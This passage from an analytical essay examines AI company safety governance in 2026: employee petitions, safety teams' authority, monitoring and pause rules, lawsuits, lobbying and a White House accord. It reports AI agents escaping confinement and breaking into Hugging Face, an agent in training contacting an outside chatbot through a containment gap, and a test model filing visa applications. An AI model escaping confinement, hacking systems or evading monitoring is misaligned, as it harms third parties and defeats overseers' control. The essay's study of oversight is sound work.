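A launch-day copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed publicly. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signatories, signed anonymously, though some of them may simply value their privacy.

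OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' petition within a day. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI's view that the world will need to pace AI's advance if it becomes fast enough, and Anthropic's statement that it supports the petition. He also quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The LinkedIn headcount for OpenAI may be far too high, since the company reportedly had about 4,500 employees earlier in 2026, which would put its share near 8%.

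By comparison, more than 95% of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. The two letters differ in many ways. For example, the earlier one had a deadline of days and concerned everyone's job. But the comparison suggests that staff unite more readily to save their company than to prepare to slow it down.

A statement that the chief executive signs can't do much to restrain him, so "Pacing the Frontier" is better understood as employees and managers jointly lobbying the government. They have good reason to lobby, because in the earlier numerical example a company gained by waiting only if its rivals also waited, and employees at one company can't arrange that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said a day after the launch that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

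Lobbying also let everyone involved carry on as before. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. Mowshowitz thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. On 28 August, a month after the launch, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki wrote soon afterwards that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The statement required so little of the companies that starting the new model didn't contradict it.

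### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 and called on colleagues across the industry to demand different conditions. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon believed OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

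Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its shares start to vest after six, so he left with none, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. That makes it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI, a competitor, but his attack on OpenAI was at least as harsh.

He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the race would push companies to cut corners. He was not a whistleblower in the usual sense, because he was making a prediction, which outsiders can't check as they could a leaked test result. Forlini (2026) complained that he left people anxious without telling them what to do.

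Two Anthropic employees publicly supported him without leaving the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and Nolan. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

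Their posts came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when managers would have had a strong reason to want silence. This is some evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak openly about the danger. But Hubinger and Marks were describing a risk Anthropic also acknowledges. An employee who said a particular model was unsafe to release would test the company's tolerance much more.

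### What have employees changed?

Employees' clearest success is the end of OpenAI's exit terms. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and Piper's reporting forced the change within days, and former employees now have less to fear if they speak out. California's law also gives some employees part of what the 2024 signers wanted, although many other people had campaigned for the law.

Employees' protests are harder to connect to decisions about models. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to staff concerns, while Axios attributes OpenAI's pause to the Hugging Face breach. The breach is the more convincing cause, since any company would have had to react to it. Staff pressure may have made the pause longer or broader, but no published document shows that.

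A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei urged the industry to "pace the frontier", a phrase from the July statement. He had signed that statement, so he probably didn't need Coxon to persuade him. Anthropic went ahead with its listing ten weeks after the resignation.

Employees could do much more if they acted together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A few dozen irreplaceable researchers could probably delay a model by refusing to work on it. No group is publicly known to have threatened to do so over a particular release. Each researcher would risk losing her unvested shares, mostly for the benefit of strangers, and she couldn't be sure that her colleagues would join her.

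These judgments are based on the employees who spoke publicly. A researcher who persuades her manager to run another month of tests has acted as a check on the company, but nobody outside will hear of it. Another may leave quietly out of fear, or to live nearer her parents. Those who stay silent may fear losing their shares, or may think the critics are wrong.

Public statements are a poor guide to what staff believe, because worried people have more reason to sign a letter and senior people can sign one at less risk to their careers. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts found that the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, but it covered the whole field, not the staff of these companies. An anonymous survey run by an outsider could ask employees whether they had ever held back a safety concern, and whether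 their shares were part of the reason.

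## How much power do safety teams have?

Objecting to a release is part of a safety researcher's job, but not of an engineer's. To do that job, a safety team needs computing power for its tests, time before the release, access to the model and to what colleagues know about it, and authority to block the release. Without that authority, even a team with six months and every log file can only write a memo that nobody has to act on. A team that can veto a release but has only nine days to test the model may miss the problems that would justify a veto.

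Outsiders can see little of how much power safety teams have. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, where many safety researchers have resigned and some have talked to journalists. Safety teams at other companies may have more power, or their members may just say less in public.

### Computing power and the 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later it disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to that amount.

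OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. According to Kahn's sources, leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the team's more ambitious ideas stalled.

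It's harder to say how far OpenAI fell short, because nobody told the team how to count the 20%. One source listed several possible readings of the promise. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing by July 2023, the team would have been due 200 units in its first year at 20% a year, 50 at 5% a year, or as few as 10 if most of the computing was to come in the fourth year. OpenAI could also argue that it had promised the computing to the research problem, which other teams went on studying. Publishing a figure for each quarter would have settled most of these questions.

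Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after Altman's return in November 2023. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member influential enough to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which suggests ordinary rationing more than punishment. The sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power.

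By August 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its models while they ran, which it estimated added 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The figure matches OpenAI's earlier promise to its Superalignment team only by coincidence. That team had to ask for its chips, whereas OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools, so nobody has to keep requesting the computing for it. But monitoring only catches models that misbehave, and doesn't replace the research Superalignment was supposed to do on how to build models that behave well.

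### How many days is enough?

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. A year later, staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate a newer model, o3, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). The newspaper spoke to eight people (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One of them, who was still testing models for OpenAI, called the shorter tests "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

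The argument for shorter tests is that more of the testing is now automated. Four days after the report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, and The Decoder described part of it as scalable testing for faster model updates. Automated tests can run thousands of questions through a model overnight. Doing six months of testing in nine days means working 20 times as fast, and automation could plausibly speed up some tests by much more than that.

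Automation doesn't speed up people, though, so an expert who needs three weeks to find out whether a model can help design a pathogen still needs three weeks. Human testers can also notice things that nobody wrote a test for, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Outsiders know when a model comes out and can read the test results the company publishes. To judge whether the testers had enough time, they would also need to know when the testers received the final version, how many experts worked on it, and which planned tests they dropped. The number of days spent testing is a poor substitute for this information, though a fall from six months to nine days is large enough to need explaining.

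For some research, OpenAI has since replaced the deadline with a security requirement. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped many training runs and tests until their computing environments met stricter security rules. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said researchers would have to wait however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This gives researchers who want to continue a reason to help finish the safety work, whereas under a deadline the safety team has to plead for more time. However, the requirement covers security during research and doesn't guarantee anyone more time to test a finished model.

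### What safety staff and outside assessors can see

Safety staff can't object to something they haven't noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over the Hugging Face attack alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. No court has tested the allegation.

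OpenAI's monitoring should make such signs harder to miss. Software inspects the model's activity as the model produces each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Any employee can also propose that the company disclose an incident publicly, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's policies. If people disagree, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

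Access can also depend on a person's standing in the company. According to some reports, Sutskever was still leading the Superalignment team remotely after November 2023, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work.

The clearest written rules on access apply to outsiders. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four research organizations would assess its models from inside the company. They get more access than most outside testers. They can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

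Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the program offers less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. At Apollo Research, one of the four, assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report. An employee worried about her manager is unlikely to tell an assessor if OpenAI has to be involved first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such programs exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

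Apollo's terms also limit what it can publish. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Readers of Apollo's reports should therefore be able to see roughly where the gaps are, which they usually can't do with a company's own test results.

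### Did OpenAI's safety teams lose influence, or just their names?

Outsiders can most easily observe whether a team exists. OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024 and told its roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other jobs in the company. It closed the AGI Readiness team next, then Mission Alignment in early 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

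The fourth case is disputed. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. The company reportedly described the change as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI then said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

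Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the newspaper had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams taking over each subject. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether those people still form a team than about who does the work.

*OpenAI Report Card* makes the pattern look worse than it was. It claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety groups since its restructuring, but Superalignment closed 17 months before the restructuring was complete. It also puts the end of Preparedness right before the Hugging Face attack, but the reported date is about two weeks after the attack.

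What happens to a safety team's people and rules can help show whether the team lost influence or was only reorganized. OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have lost influence. Its leaders couldn't get the chips they asked for, both resigned, and by August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months, according to Fortune. Goldman (2024) cites a report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its broader research. That may have let some projects continue, but without anyone senior whose main job was to defend them.

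The evidence on Preparedness is mixed. If its subject leaders report to the head of safety, they haven't been moved under product managers. Within weeks of the reported closure, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run and imposing stricter security rules. A company that had stopped listening to its safety staff probably wouldn't have taken these steps, though the attack and the abilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, gave OpenAI little choice.

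Dylan Scandinaro, who had led OpenAI's Preparedness team since February, moved to work on AI that improves itself. The safety leader Johannes Heidecke had recently left the company, as had its ethics chief and its chief futurist, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Constantin points out that no single team now has a full view of the risks. This matters for dangers that span several subjects, such as an AI that uses its hacking skills to get more computing power and improve itself.

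Companies face a trade-off in where they put these specialists. A cyber specialist who works beside the engineers will probably hear about a problem earlier than one in a separate department. But she depends on those engineers for help and goodwill, so she may find it harder to tell them that their launch has to wait. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise separating work that is easy to measure from work that isn't, which favors a separate department.

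### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule?

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's abilities are. A "High" rating means the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A "Critical" rating means the model could open unprecedented new routes, and safeguards must be in place during development too, as OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. A release then passes through several hands:

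| Who | Role | Is the decision binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Test the model and report the results | No |
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders | Recommends safeguards | No, OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approves or rejects the recommendation | Yes, unless the board committee steps in |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board | Oversees these decisions and can halt a release | Yes |

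The people who do the testing have no vote. Under the first framework, from 2023, the chief executive appointed the SAG's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, so he chose who would advise on whether to hold back his product. The 2025 version didn't name the members, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out, so outsiders couldn't check how many of them had a stake in the launch.

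In November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews at three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to customers. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, but it apparently doesn't have to review them all.

In the dispute over a two-month delay, the safety team would take its unexplained results to the SAG. The SAG could recommend waiting, and the executives could refuse because the model had passed every required test. The outcome would then depend on the SSC, which, according to Quartz, learns about safety evaluations from briefings by the company's leaders. A researcher who lost the argument would have to hope that those leaders presented her side fairly, or find another way to reach the committee.

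The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much of this process outsiders can follow. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that the model might have Critical hacking abilities and extended its strictest monitoring to all of the model's work with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. By 10 September, OpenAI was offering banks a product that ran on Astra.

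These dates show that a test result led to stronger safeguards and that the model still reached customers within five weeks. But the SAG may have received every safeguard it recommended, or it may have asked for another three months and been refused. To find out, outsiders would have to compare its recommendation with what the executives approved.

Safety staff have firmer authority over research than over releases. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, an unexplained result is enough to stop the work, whereas before a release it would only lead to debate.

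An incident on 20 September suggests that the 30-minute rule did not yet work well. An agent in training found a gap in its confinement and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but stopping the run took two and a half hours. If the rule applied, staff missed it by a wide margin. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. It has also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, but only after someone gives the order.

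Anthropic's executives also decide on releases, and the board can overrule them. As with Astra, the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos changed the terms of its release, but the founders and the trustees agreed about it, so no one had to be overruled. A safety researcher who couldn't persuade the executives would need the directors' support, because the trustees can't stop a release themselves.

### Safety staff have interests too

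A company also has good reasons not to give its safety team everything it asks for. The more dangerous a model seems, the stronger the team's case for chips, staff and influence. The team is also more likely to be blamed for approving a model that does great harm than for delaying a harmless one, because everyone will find out about the harm, while nobody can prove that the delay was unnecessary. Even honest people in this position may ask for more caution than the risk justifies.

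OpenAI may have refused Superalignment's requests because of a judgment about research rather than a lack of concern for safety. When Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman responded by calling for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". They put much more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. A researcher whose project loses its funding isn't a neutral judge of that choice, and Leike went on to join Anthropic, which benefits if people think OpenAI is careless. However, several of Kahn's sources had a financial reason to stay silent, because they feared that talking would lose them their jobs or their OpenAI shares.

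One way to check whether a safety team exaggerates is to track how many of its warnings prove correct. Staff can eventually classify most of OpenAI's monitoring alerts as real or false. If 95% are false, researchers who keep losing hours of work have a fair complaint, but if half are real, managers will find it hard to call the team alarmist. OpenAI could publish the rate without revealing much about its models. This method works less well for rare catastrophes, because a team could be right to worry every year and never see one.

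Some critics worry that safety teams make dangerous releases look respectable. A company that publishes its safety team's test results appears careful, whether or not the team could have stopped the launch. A researcher who stays may make a model somewhat safer while also making it easier to sell. She can withdraw her support by resigning publicly, as Leike did, but she can do this only once, and she then loses access to the test results.

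When he joined the SSC, Christiano tried to avoid this problem by saying that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices. Two months later, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, California quoted his warning about losing control of AI.

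## How does exposure to regulators change what companies do?

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, already supervises OpenAI's charity and can enforce the terms of the 2025 restructuring. On 16 November 2026, in the lawsuit that quoted Christiano, he asked a court to change how OpenAI tests its models. Officials like him can make harm more expensive for a company and force it to hand over information. Companies respond partly by taking more care and partly by trying to shape the rules. Governments can also press for less caution. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop limits on military use of Claude, and labeled the company a supply chain risk when it refused.

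### How large would a penalty have to be?

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, about a month later. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. The lawsuit followed within seven weeks.

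California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both laws apply to any business, so an AI company can be sued without breaking a rule about AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Other developers have had similar incidents, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's testing was adequate.

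Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total depends on how the court counts violations. The table compares three possible counts with OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day.

| Violations | Penalty | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much revenue |
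|---|---|---|
| 80, one for each known incident | $200,000 | About 2 minutes |
| 200,000 | $500 million | Under 4 days |
| 1.2 million | $3 billion | About 22 days |

The last row matches the earlier release example, in which the company gained $3 billion by not waiting two months. A fine the company was sure it would have to pay would change that decision only if it exceeded $3 billion. If executives expected to pay only one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed $30 billion. A fine set as a percentage of revenue also remains a stronger deterrent as a company grows than a fixed sum per violation, because it rises with revenue.

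The suit also asks the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. These requirements could matter much more than the money. Once a court orders a safeguard, executives can no longer weigh its cost against the chance of a fine. Research is also delayed when the tests it depends on have to wait for a secure environment.

It's hard to tell how much the threat of legal action has already changed what OpenAI does. It tightened its research security in August, before Bonta announced his investigation. The attack and the bad publicity were reason enough to do that, although the company's lawyers presumably expected a lawsuit.

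### Investigations and what staff write down

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began its own inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* called the inquiry the first official US enforcement action on rogue AI agents. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

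Each FTC demand to OpenAI and Anthropic is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare a company's public claims about safety with its internal records. As of October, it planned to question senior executives under oath and send demands to other organizations. The demands don't accuse either company of breaking the law.

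The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that leads to a real hack. Regulators can have competing interests too. Ferguson sits on the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* described as more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulating it.

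An investigation examines past events, while a reporting duty requires a company to tell officials about an incident soon after it happens. California's SB 53 requires this for serious incidents. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security duty and not voluntary. It didn't say how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that didn't report, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

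Officials have learned of some odd incidents from the companies themselves. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August, and one more in May. The department processed none of them. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. These disclosures don't prove that reporting duties work, because a company has its own reasons to warn a government department before the department notices.

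Records that help officials can also hurt the company that keeps them. If an OpenAI engineer wrote in a message that something looked wrong, the message would help California prove that the company missed warning signs. Mentioning the worry over lunch instead would leave much less evidence.

Suppose a written warning would help a company cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5%. If the accident happens anyway, the warning makes the company look negligent and doubles its losses to $200 million. Its expected loss is $10 million both with the warning (5% of $200 million) and without it (10% of $100 million). The company gains nothing from the warning, even though it halves the risk to everyone else. If the warning more than doubled the company's losses, a manager who cared only about money would prefer that nobody wrote it.

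Lawyers' advice could lead AI companies to document safety problems more thoroughly but fix them more slowly. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* recommends that companies catalog their safety and misalignment incidents, make sure that public statements match internal records, and review their rules on document retention and privilege. Privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. These steps are ordinary preparation for an investigation. But if a safety team learns to send every worrying result to a lawyer first, fewer engineers may see it, and the company may take longer to fix the problem.

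The evidence that AI researchers now write less down is indirect. A company that kept fewer records would lose its best defense, which is proof that it acted on warnings. Regulators can give companies more reason to record warnings by treating those that report them early more leniently than those that hide them. In the example, if a prompt report kept the loss at $100 million, writing the warning down would save the company $5 million.

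### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies that expect new rules have a reason to get involved before lawmakers finish writing them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, calls his approach "reverse federalism". He wants large states to adopt similar rules, which would work as a national standard without Congress. Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI had influenced the AI transparency laws of California and New York. Its new state policy hires included Jessica Schumer, a daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, and a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House.

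After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking him to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. *OpenAI Report Card* mentions the letter but criticizes OpenAI's own reforms for remaining voluntary.

OpenAI's campaign on children's safety went less smoothly. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill on chatbots and children sponsored by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The group filed a ballot initiative to restore the protections, and OpenAI introduced a competing one. In January 2026 the two agreed on a compromise initiative, which other advocates said would shield AI companies from liability. OpenAI and Common Sense Media later put it on hold and turned to the legislature. OpenAI pledged $10 million to a coalition supporting that effort and was its only funder as of April. Some of the child safety groups that the coalition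 approached said they hadn't known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew.

Anthropic has generally asked for more regulation than its rivals. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* compared the advice on AI policy that several companies sent the Trump administration in March 2025. Anthropic wrote that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them. It also wanted tighter export controls on AI chips. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, and argued that developers should not be responsible for customers' misuse.

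In the 2026 elections, people connected to the two companies paid for opposing campaigns:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half of the $80 million raised |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
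| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Brockman gave money under his own name, while Anthropic gave as a company. Anthropic's share was about $40 million, or roughly five hours of revenue at its third-quarter pace, which is small for a company whose next model may depend on what Congress decides. The information about donors comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

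The win rates don't show which group had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The two sides opposed each other directly in a Democratic House primary in New York, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, who had designed the state's AI law. Bores lost after Leading the Future's network spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him.

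The Bores race led Brockman to back out of giving another $25 million to Leading the Future, after heavy criticism from OpenAI employees. He had already given the group $25 million in 2026. Staff pressure seems to have worked better on this political donation than on any known release, perhaps because the employees lost nothing when he dropped it.

OpenAI has also used legal demands on its critics. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed more nonprofits than previously known. A company in a lawsuit may legitimately need evidence from outsiders. But a small charity has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, and other critics who hear about it may decide to say less.

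### Do companies want rules that suit themselves?

One can read this activity as an attempt by large companies to write their own rules. A company that helps draft a law can suggest duties it already performs, so the law costs it little and gives it official approval. Rules with fixed costs, such as an annual audit, are harder for a small company to afford than for one with $50 billion in revenue. OpenAI's request for mandatory shutdown controls fits this interpretation fairly well, since by November it had built such a control for its own research models.

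The same request also fits a more generous explanation. In the release example, the company lost far less by waiting when its rivals waited too, so a company that wants to be careful has good reason to ask for a law that binds everyone. If OpenAI has already paid for a safeguard and xAI hasn't, a rule requiring it of both removes xAI's cost advantage, and the public benefits from a second company having the safeguard.

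When a company proposes a rule, what the rule would do matters more than the company's motives. A self-interested company can still propose a good rule. If the proposal would have forced its sponsor to delay a recent model, the sponsor is offering to give something up. A proposal that would have required no changes from its sponsor but many from smaller rivals looks more like a barrier to competition. Many proposals will fall between these cases.

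The effect of federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, depends almost entirely on the law's details. A strict national standard would remove much of the penalty for caution across the country. A weak one would greatly benefit the companies by overriding stronger state laws. *A deal not worth making* (Transformer, 2025) argues that safety advocates should accept preemption only on the most severe risks, and only in exchange for federal rules on those same risks.

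Trump has tried to block state laws without such an exchange. In 2025 he signed an executive order aimed at stopping state legislation on AI safety. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI.

### When the government wants fewer limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk.

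Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, ruling that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticizing its views on the use of AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defense work. The ruling doesn't stop other parts of the federal government from using Claude. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

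The appeals court's reasoning should worry any developer that builds refusals into its models. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to stop the model from doing work the contract allowed.

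The Pentagon has a serious point, because elected officials answer for military decisions and a commander can't plan around a tool whose supplier might change what it agrees to do. But "all lawful purposes" is a broad phrase when the technology is newer than most of the laws. Software that can read millions of messages makes some kinds of surveillance practical that lawmakers never had to consider. Anthropic can also argue that a supplier who states its limits in advance is easier to plan around than one who discovers them later.

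The dispute cost Anthropic little direct revenue, since the whole contract was worth slightly more than one day of its third-quarter sales. The ban on contractors could cost more, because a defense firm that has to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work may find it simpler to use another model everywhere. Anthropic kept its limits anyway. A smaller company that depended on government work might well have given them up, and rivals have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses.

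The case also complicates the argument for giving governments more power over AI companies. An agency that can forbid a dangerous release may, under different leadership, use its power to punish a company for refusing to allow a dangerous use. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by writing specific duties into the law and letting courts review how officials apply them. Two courts conducted such reviews in this case and reached different results.

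### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee should oversee the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

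The accord creates no legal duty, and it has no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose an auditor it likes and a test it expects to pass. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord commits OpenAI and Anthropic to little that they didn't already have or plan. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee and was arranging for outside assessors, and Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk. The promise of an independent board committee could matter more at xAI, where Musk has so much control, if the company takes it seriously.

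An agreement like this could in principle ease the race between companies, and their promise to meet regularly and set standards may help. But the accord doesn't require companies to delay a release after a bad audit, and a rival that fails one has no duty to publish the result. Companies therefore had almost the same reasons to rush on 30 September as they had before the 29th.

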